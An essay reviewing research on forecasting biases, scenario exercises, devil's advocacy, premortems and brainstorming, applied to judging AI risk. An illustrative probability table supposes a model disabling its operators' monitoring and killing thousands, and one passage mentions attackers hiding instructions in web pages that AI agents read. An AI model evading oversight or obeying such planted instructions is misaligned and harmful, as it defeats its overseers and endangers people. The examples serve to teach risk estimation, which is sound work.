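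One fair objection to these forecasting tests is that each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland had also received an idea that the others may have missed, and perhaps 0.14% was the worse of the two estimates. This objection doesn't apply when the same person sees both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error rate in a new group fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to have caused about half of the mistakes.

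Some of the errors might still come from language, since "probable" can suggest "plausible" in ordinary speech. One experiment avoided the word by offering 59 people a hypothetical bet on which sequence of colours would turn up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green added, so it could never win unless the first also won. Yet 63% chose the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die. People can recognise the correct reasoning when it is presented to them. In a similar problem, 76% of another group picked the correct argument over a tempting wrong one.

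Explanations are especially effective at making a story seem likely. Students read about John P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. They ranked the finding that he had murdered an employee below the finding that he had done so to keep the employee from informing on him, although the second is less probable because it excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge. According to Tversky and Kahneman, an added cause or motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind at once, all of which a good scenario writer looks for in a detail.

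Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be after its cause than how likely both are to happen. If Soviet troops had invaded Poland, a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been quite likely. Forecasters who start from that probability do not lower their estimate enough to account for how unlikely the invasion was.

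### A seven-step story about AI

The probability of a story falls quickly as events are added. Suppose that each event in the invented story below has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Event added to the story | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|
| A company automates most of its AI research | 80% |
| Its systems pull well ahead of every competitor's | 64% |
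| Its government takes control of the project | 51% |
| Spies from a rival state copy the model's weights | 41% |
| Both states rush the model into military use | 33% |
| The model disables the monitoring its operators rely on | 26% |
| It causes a disaster that kills thousands of people | 21% |

The last figure is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 0.21. A reader may well finish the story feeling it is about 80% likely, because no single step was hard to accept. The steps also support one another, since the company's lead explains why the government steps in, and the government's involvement explains why spies take an interest. Someone who read only the first and last rows might find the jump between them far-fetched, although that shorter story is at least as probable as the full one.

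Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the lesson to futurists and suggests counting the details they attach to their predictions, such as a date or the name of a country. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect to a lawyer filling gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and persuasive, but they can only make it less likely to be true.

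But 21% is the chance of this particular story, and the disaster could happen in other ways. If the disaster still has a 10% chance of happening when the story fails at some step, its total probability is 0.21 + (0.79 × 0.10), or about 29%. Critics therefore also make a mistake when they dismiss a danger because one account of it has many steps. The steps make that account improbable, but the danger may come about in many other ways.

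Detailed stories can also make good outcomes seem too likely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios biases people towards outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A company's description of how it will keep an AI system under control can have this effect. If the plan depends on ten safeguards all working, and each has a 95% chance of working given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten work is only about 60%.

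### Support theory and the unpacking effect

Unlike the conjunction fallacy, which comes from adding events to a story, the unpacking effect comes from dividing one event into its possible forms, as when somebody replaces "an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure" with a list of attacks on power grids, water systems, hospitals and so on. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of the effect in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

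Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, then naming them can increase the support for A but not reduce it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

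The left-hand side is the support for the general description, and the right-hand side is the support once both forms are named. Naming them may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make remembered ones more vivid. Unpacking B instead increases the denominator, so the judged probability of A falls.

The next example uses invented numbers. Suppose the next big failure at an AI company must have exactly one of three causes, and somebody asks about each cause separately, grouping the other two as "some other cause".

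| Cause | Support when named | Support for "some other cause" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 5 | 3 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Cyberattack | 3 | 4.5 | 3/7.5 = 0.40 |
| Power cut | 2 | 6 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.275 |

Only one cause can be the real one, so the probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to more because each cause has less support when it is included in "some other cause" than when the question names it. If every question named all three causes, the judged probabilities would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.

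Checking only that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 100% will not reveal the error, because it disappears when there are only two possibilities. Someone who gives a 30% chance to a disaster will normally give 70% to no disaster, as the formula implies. Tversky and Koehler report that in their experiments, people's probabilities for two alternatives added up to 100%, but their probabilities for more than two added up to more than 100%.

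They also found that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies rather than probabilities. The conjunction fallacy also becomes much rarer when people are asked for a count, such as how many men out of 100 have had a heart attack and are over 55. Psychologists disagree about the reason. Counting may make it easier to see that one group is part of the other, or it may just be less ambiguous than "probability". Someone running a scenario workshop could ask in how many of 100 possible versions of the next decade an event occurs. This takes little effort, though people can't actually count possible decades the way they can count patients.

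### Tetlock's experiments with political experts

Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts work through scenarios in their own field, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on almost 20 years of forecasts. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Tetlock placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, to "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

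In the scenario experiments, Tetlock asked experts to imagine different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which then seemed at risk of breaking up. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

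The scenarios became increasingly specific. Quebec might secede and the rest of the country then break up, with the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario while Alberta moved closer to the United States. The experts gave each branch some probability because it seemed plausible, but they did not reduce the probabilities of the others by an equal amount. This unpacking effect came from an exercise much like those that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence.

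Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that imagining a scenario raised its judged likelihood more among experts than among "dilettantes", professionals judging a subject outside their speciality. The effect was also larger for scenarios involving change than for those in which things stayed as they were, and larger among foxes than among hedgehogs. More detailed scenarios increased the excess. Foxes judging their own subject were therefore the most vulnerable, though they are the people one would otherwise most want to consult. One likely reason is that specialists can supply convincing details for almost any branch, and foxes are willing to take each branch seriously. Hedgehogs' dogmatism protected them in this case because it led them to dismiss the strange branches.

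Dividing every estimate by 1.58 brings a total of 158% down to 100%, but it does not correct any distortion in the estimates' relative sizes. For example, an expert might begin by giving Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of surviving. After the exercise, the expert's estimates might add up to 70% for the various kinds of break-up and 88% for the various kinds of survival. Rescaling these to total 100% makes break-up 44% likely, more than double the original estimate, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

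When Tetlock's foxes saw that their numbers were incoherent, they similarly tended to move towards the relative probabilities from the scenario exercise. Hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts. An arithmetical correction can therefore make an expert's beliefs coherent while preserving most of the distortion introduced by the stories.

It is harder to establish whether the exercise also made forecasts less accurate. Caplan reports that it led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and two subjects are a small sample. Canada is also an awkward test case because Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. A narrow win for independence would have made the experts swayed by the scenarios look far-sighted. The forecasts were incoherent however the vote went, because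 the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to 158%.

Scenario training helped forecasters in the later tournament, but that does not necessarily contradict these results. The training included warnings against the errors Tetlock had seen, and forecasters answering short-term questions could soon use the news to correct fanciful estimates. The experts on Canada were imagining more distant events, and they had neither the warnings nor the quick feedback.

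Tetlock also studied scenarios about the past. People who know how an event turned out tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were, and imagining other outcomes reduced this hindsight bias. But experts who imagined alternative histories again gave probabilities adding up to far more than 100%, foxes most of all. By contrast, Tetlock and Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts who were strongly committed to a theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the suggestion that history had nearly gone another way. An exercise that makes open-minded people too credulous may have little effect on the people it was designed for, as the freight workshops also suggested.

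Published AI scenarios mostly describe change, often in great detail, and many of their readers know the field well and pride themselves on being open-minded. If Tetlock's pattern holds here, these readers will overestimate the scenarios' probability more than a sceptical outsider would. The outsider's estimates may still be less accurate, because dismissing every scenario doesn't help identify which ones deserve attention.

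### Imagining a single event

Tetlock's experts compared many possibilities, so it is hard to know which part of the exercise changed their estimates. Some earlier experiments were simpler. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although the exercise gave them no information about the voters.

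*Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) reports experiments in which people imagined events happening to themselves. Those who imagined being arrested for a crime, for example, then thought this more likely to happen to them. In one experiment, householders who imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later than those who had only heard about its advantages. This suggests that imagining a scenario can affect what people do as well as how likely they think it is.

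The usual explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this by giving students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. When people estimated how many words of each kind would appear in four pages of a novel, their median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for the larger category.

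If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, then trying and failing to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told some students about an invented disease with symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and told others that its symptoms were obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it was less likely.

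Some AI risks are easier to imagine than others. Most people can picture a swarm of armed drones, but it is much harder to picture thousands of organisations gradually handing over decisions until nobody can easily take them back. A workshop that spends an hour on each might leave participants more worried about the drones and less worried about the gradual handover than they were before, whatever the real probabilities. It would be a mistake to treat participants' difficulty in imagining a harm as evidence that it is unlikely.

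These three studies deserve less confidence than the work on conjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman found the conjunction fallacy in medical prognoses, sport, criminal cases and political forecasts, and later researchers have reproduced it many times, though they disagree about its cause. The imagination studies are older laboratory experiments on narrower questions. Tetlock's results indirectly support the first two, because different people doing a different task erred in the same direction. They are not a direct replication, since his experts also reasoned about causes and compared alternatives. His results also do not support the claim about hard-to-imagine events, for which the evidence is much weaker.

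The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts, but it could outlast the exercise. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) suggests that a person's first estimate of a risk tends to anchor later ones, and that this is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. If officials first estimate an AI risk just after reading a gripping story about it, they may adjust that number for years without reconsidering where it came from.

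### When unpacking corrects an estimate

The evidence so far seems to favour leaving risks packed into broad categories, but people also overlook causes that nobody mentions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, with a final branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with several important branches missing. The causes on those branches were still possible, so all their probability should have moved to "all other problems". People moved only part of it, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake even though they must have known about the missing causes.

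Support theory can explain this result, because "all other problems" is a packed description and attracts too little support. The practical conclusion is the reverse of Tetlock's, since his experts assigned too much probability after spelling out possibilities, whereas the mechanics assigned too little when possibilities were left out. Either error could explain the Istanbul forecasters' estimates. The conjunction rule requires a diplomatic break to be at least as probable as an invasion and a break together, but it does not show whether 0.47% was too high for the combination or 0.14% was too low for the break alone.

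Whether listing separate causes improves an estimate depends on where the original estimate came from. Suppose an insurer knows from its records that 1 house in 300 has a fire each year. An analyst then estimates the probability of each cause, such as kitchen fires, faulty wiring, arson and lightning, and gets a total of 1 in 100. The records already count fires from every cause, including those nobody has thought of, so the analyst's total is almost certainly too high.

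Suppose a bank estimates the chance of a serious loss from its AI agents by adding up the causes its staff can think of, such as coding errors and leaked passwords. Somebody then points out that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The estimate left this out, and there is independent evidence that such attacks work, so raising the total corrects the estimate. Unpacking can improve an estimate built by adding up causes, but it does little to improve one built by counting outcomes, unless conditions have changed since the count.

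Even when an estimate should be raised, the increase can be too large, because people seldom write down a probability as small as 0.05%. A list of 20 remote dangers at 1% each adds up to 20% if they are mutually exclusive. Scenarios can also overlap: "a cyberattack on a hospital" and "an attack by criminals using AI" may be the same event, and adding their probabilities would then count it twice.

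For the largest AI risks, there is no record of outcomes against which to check an estimate. Someone who raises their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 10% after a workshop may have recognised causes they had overlooked, like a mechanic shown a complete fault diagram, or may have been swayed by detailed scenarios, like Tetlock's foxes. The size of the change doesn't show which happened. It helps to ask what evidence came with each added detail. A demonstrated attack or a known weakness in a safeguard is a reason to change the estimate. A coherent sequence of events is a much weaker reason, since almost any competent writer can produce one.

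It also helps to unpack both catastrophe and its absence into specific scenarios. Most workshops on AI risk spell out several ways for things to go wrong and leave "no catastrophe" as a single vague alternative. By Tversky and Koehler's formula, this raises the judged probability of catastrophe, because the disasters gain support from being described in detail and the vague alternative does not. Participants could spend as long on the ways a disaster might not happen, such as progress stalling, a safeguard working, an early accident frightening governments into acting, or the attackers proving incompetent. They would then divide 100 points among all the outcomes, so that any increase in one has to come from another.

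## Do red teams, devil's advocates and premortems improve group judgement?

A group that has already settled on an answer will find it hard to give every outcome equal attention. People with doubts may keep quiet because their manager wrote the plan, or because nobody else seems worried. Some organisations therefore make criticism an official task by appointing a red team, asking one person to act as devil's advocate, or holding a premortem.

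### Attacking a plan and attacking a model

Testers who red-team an AI model can often see at once whether it has produced something it should not. They can repeat the attempt thousands of times and count how often it works before and after a fix. An organisational red team has a vaguer target, such as a company's belief that it would notice a dangerous ability before releasing a model, or its plan for responding if somebody steals the weights. It may take years to find out whether the team's objections were right, and if the company changes the plan in response, nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise.

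Organisational critics also have to persuade people. Executives can ignore an objection and decline to promote whoever raised it. Finding hundreds of faults in a model does not show that a company's executives will listen to an employee who argues that the launch date is reckless. Evidence about organisational critics is also a poor guide to model testing, because it mostly concerns how people respond to a colleague's criticism, and testers can record what a model does without persuading anyone.

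### Assigned and authentic dissent

In devil's advocacy, one person looks for the weakest assumptions in a group's proposal and makes the best case against it, whatever they privately think. The group then keeps, changes or drops the proposal. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. If a company planned to publish a model's weights, a devil's advocate could argue that the company had underestimated misuse. In a dialectical inquiry, the critics would also have to propose and defend an alternative, such as selling access through the company's own servers.

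In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the results of experiments on devil's advocacy in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods had improved group performance compared with relying on experts without any organised conflict.

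Comparing people who receive a recommendation and a critique with people who receive only the recommendation is not a very demanding test, because part of the benefit may come from the extra material. There is less evidence for choosing one method over the other. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared them in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

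The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her description of an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person, B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that B sincerely held this view, and others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were programmed in advance and were identical in both conditions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated each participant's own ideas from paraphrases of other people's.

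Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, describe an earlier study comparing the two, in which the devil's advocate mainly seemed to make people reinforce their original view. Participants in that study did not know what the advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. In the new experiment, some participants knew that the advocate held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate did not, and some did not know either way. The researchers also measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. Authentic dissent did better than all three kinds of role-play.

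The result is most surprising for the advocate who was known to believe the assigned position. That person held the same opinion as the authentic dissenter, yet being asked to argue for it seems to have weakened the effect. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. Her explanation fits the advocate who didn't believe the position better than the one who did.

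Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, since a devil's advocate can be better than no dissent and worse than sincere dissent. An organisation that already has a sincere critic should therefore let that person speak before it appoints an artificial one. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. Companies cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but they can choose team members who already do. An appointed critic may even do harm if executives come away believing they have answered every objection. These findings all come from short exercises among people with little at stake, and a sincere dissenter in a real company may face hostility that no experiment reproduced.

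Sometimes a group's main problem is that one member knows something the others do not. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes experiments in which each team member has a different clue and the team can find the best option only by combining them. Teams often fail to share the clues. A devil's advocate who has not heard the missing clue can criticise the favoured option at length and still overlook its main fault.

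### How a premortem works

A premortem asks everyone for objections. The psychologist Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the procedure:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
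4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads out a different one, and they continue until the team has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, participants write alone before anyone speaks, so nobody can simply agree with the first speaker. Assuming that the plan has failed also makes criticism less awkward, because a person who explains the failure is doing what the leader asked.

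In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. As in the experiments with hidden clues, the people in the room already knew, between them, both the problem and its solution. The story shows how a premortem might help, but Klein devised the method and chose the examples.

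### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that people who imagined that an outcome had already happened were 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. The figure has since appeared in advice on building AI systems. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) recommends premortems to designers and repeats the claim that people "correctly" identify 30% more reasons. A later version, *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), repeats the figure without the word "correctly".

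The original result was more modest. Collins's *The premortem* reports that people in the 1989 study gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. If a team lists thirteen reasons for a failure instead of ten, the extra three may include the fault that would have made the project fail, or they may all be trivial.

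A premortem asks people both to look back from an imagined future and to treat the failure as certain. Collins attributes the benefit to the certainty. If that is right, a leader does not need to set the scene in a future year such as 2030, but does need to rule out the answer "it will probably be fine".

### Trials of the premortem

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the whole premortem technique. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, each using one of five procedures. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

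*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence. In its first experiment, 53 students saw a plan for responding to a security breach at their university that gave everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined that it had succeeded or those who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between premortems done alone and in groups, though it was too small to rule one out.

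Both papers treat the loss of confidence as a benefit, because people are usually too optimistic about their plans. But even a useless exercise would probably lower confidence. John Carroll's election experiment had already shown that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, and a premortem makes people imagine failure, so it would presumably lower confidence in a sound plan too. To show that judgement had improved, researchers would have to find that people lost more confidence in bad plans than in good ones, but each of these experiments used only one plan.

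Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) measured something more useful, the creativity and plausibility of the risks that teams identified. As Collins reports, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored each risk without knowing which method the team had used.

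The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both scales and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding problems that had affected the real project but that its planners had missed. This is the best evidence here that a premortem helps people notice risks that matter, and it comes from professionals doing work close to their own. However, there were only about 20 teams, and they all studied the same torpedo.

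Finding a risk is only useful if somebody acts on it. In a field experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a premortem for half the exercises and their usual military method for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The cadets got results within minutes, so the premortem may have helped them avoid mistakes they would soon have discovered anyway. A company planning for the next five years has more to gain from foresight but will find it much harder to tell whether the exercise helped.

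Larger experiments on individuals are less encouraging. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports three studies and a pilot, conducted with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined failure, while others imagined success, imagined an unspecified outcome or did nothing. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

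Luck decides many basketball games, so some of these excuses may have been accurate. The same habit would be more worrying in a company. If managers at an AI developer blame an imagined disaster on a reckless competitor and a slow regulator, they may end up less confident without having found anything to change. A facilitator could ask for at least one cause that the participants control, though Gandhi did not test this.

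Klein's instruction to write down every reason may also backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. They found that the effect on confidence depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to find a twelfth way for a plan to fail may conclude that the plan is safe, when the difficulty may only reflect a lack of imagination, as with the invented disease whose symptoms were hard to picture.

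### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies routinely use such methods. After the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a 2004 American law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", set procedures for reasoning about evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). A US government handbook claims that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence.

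In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

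This rule is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite theory and ignoring evidence against it, but it can give strange results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and a fifth strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. Hypothesis B has one piece weakly in its favour, one weakly against it and three neutral, so it scores −1. ACH ranks B as more likely, even though most of the evidence favours A.

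Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of about 14 months' experience, into two groups. One group received its scheduled ACH training and had to use the method. The other could work however it liked and took the training afterwards. Both groups read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common 12 traits, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these traits a detained man had. They then judged how likely he was to belong to each tribe.

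The correct probabilities can be calculated by multiplying each tribe's share of the population by the probabilities that a member would match the man on each of the 12 traits, then rescaling the four results to add up to 100%. This assumes that the traits are independent within each tribe. The results are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Each analyst's error was the average gap between these figures and the analyst's own.

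| Measure | Analysts using ACH | Analysts free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Match with the correct ranking of tribes (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Match between ratings of each trait's usefulness and its real usefulness (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit of ACH to considerable harm, but they do not support the handbook's claim. Both groups showed a large unpacking effect. When asked only whether the man belonged to one of the two friendly tribes or one of the two hostile ones, participants gave probabilities that added up to about 1, as support theory predicts.

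One clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at recognising which traits were informative. Their probabilities were no more accurate, however, perhaps because ACH gave them no sensible way to combine what they had learned. A workshop on AI risk could likewise make people better at evaluating evidence without making them better at estimating probabilities.

Defenders of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can reply that real intelligence work is messier than the experiment. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. Their argument is persuasive about weighing evidence, but it overlooks that ACH is also meant to make analysts consider explanations that had not occurred to them. The experiment could not test this because it gave participants all four possibilities.

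Correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards worked better than training the analysts. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 became 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This cut the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut it further to 0.09, and averaging those of just two or three analysts achieved most of that further reduction.

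These reductions are less impressive than they sound. By the same measure, answering 25% for every tribe, regardless of the evidence, would have given an error of about 0.13, and repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given one of about 0.10. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' judgements. However, averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when it was applied to the analysts' judgements, so the analysts had some knowledge for it to bring out.

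A workshop can easily collect private estimates from several people, make each person's estimates add up to 100%, and average them. These two corrections would not have fixed the estimates of Tetlock's experts, whose scenarios had inflated some possibilities far more than others. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but if everyone has just heard the same frightening story, their errors will probably be in the same direction and remain in the average.

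### Premortems and "nightmares" in organisations

Organisations have adopted premortems mainly because of their own experience with the technique. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, studied several years of use after members of its risk management team said that premortems in particular had greatly improved their ability to identify risks. Such reports are encouraging, but Crawford's interviews about scenario planning suggested that people who enjoy an exercise tend to credit it with results.

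Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on American government strategy, are more candid about the drawbacks. News of a premortem could leak to Congress or the press and weaken support for the strategy. Participants could also use the exercise to water down the plan or drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

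AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. A document in which staff explain how their product could kill people would embarrass the company if it reached the press and do more damage in court. Secrecy makes people more candid, but if nobody keeps the list, nobody can check later whether it named the problems that occurred or whether anyone acted on it, which makes the method hard to evaluate.

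A more recent article in Harvard Business Review, *What Are Your Company's AI Nightmares?* (2026), argues that the usual corporate programme of AI values and policies is too slow, too vague and too hard to communicate. It advises companies to focus instead on their "AI ethical nightmares", the worst things their AI systems could do. A hospital, for example, might replace a statement about fairness with the specific fear that its software will send heart attack patients home. Staff would then know what to prevent and could test whether a safeguard prevented it.

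The article bases its verdict on how complex AI risks have become and on its author's nearly ten years of designing such programmes for large companies. That inside experience gives the criticism some weight, but a consultant offering a new approach also has a reason to find fault with the old one. Neither the complexity of the risks nor the author's experience is a measured outcome, such as fewer accidents at companies that made the change.

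A list of nightmares also differs from a premortem because it starts with a company's worst outcomes rather than the failure of a particular plan. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and premortems and a worst-case method produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, although of different kinds. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method. Most companies' plans for AI agents are complex and unfamiliar, so this result modestly supports holding a premortem on each plan as well as listing nightmares.

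## Do stories and fiction help people think of more AI risks?

In Klein's premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and write down possible reasons alone before anyone speaks. Research on brainstorming suggests that any group trying to list risks should also begin by writing alone, whether it starts from a plan or a story.

### Why people produce more ideas apart

In the 1950s Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularised brainstorming. He told groups to produce as many ideas as they could, welcome wild ones, improve on one another's suggestions and avoid criticism. He claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in such a group as alone.

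*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared people talking together with the same number of people working alone. The researchers pooled the ideas of those working alone and counted duplicates once. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 experiments. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments. In the first, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". When the boys expected their individual performance to be assessed, four boys working separately produced an average of 84 different ideas in total, compared with 32 for four boys talking together. Those working separately also produced more good ideas, about 13 per group of four compared with 3. The average quality of the ideas hardly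 differed.

People in a group might leave the work to others, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. To test the effect of waiting, Diehl and Stroebe put some students in separate rooms, with lights that showed when someone else was talking. Some could speak only when nobody else was speaking, and others could ignore the lights.

| How four students worked | Different ideas |
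|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, hearing one another, waiting for a turn | 38 |
| Separate rooms, not hearing one another, waiting for a turn | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Alone, without lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when students could not hear one another. Fear of the group's reaction and the distraction of listening therefore can't explain most of the loss. The ordinary groups weren't short of time either, since talk filled only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone waiting to mention one has little room to develop another. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference was very large and agrees with the earlier experiments.

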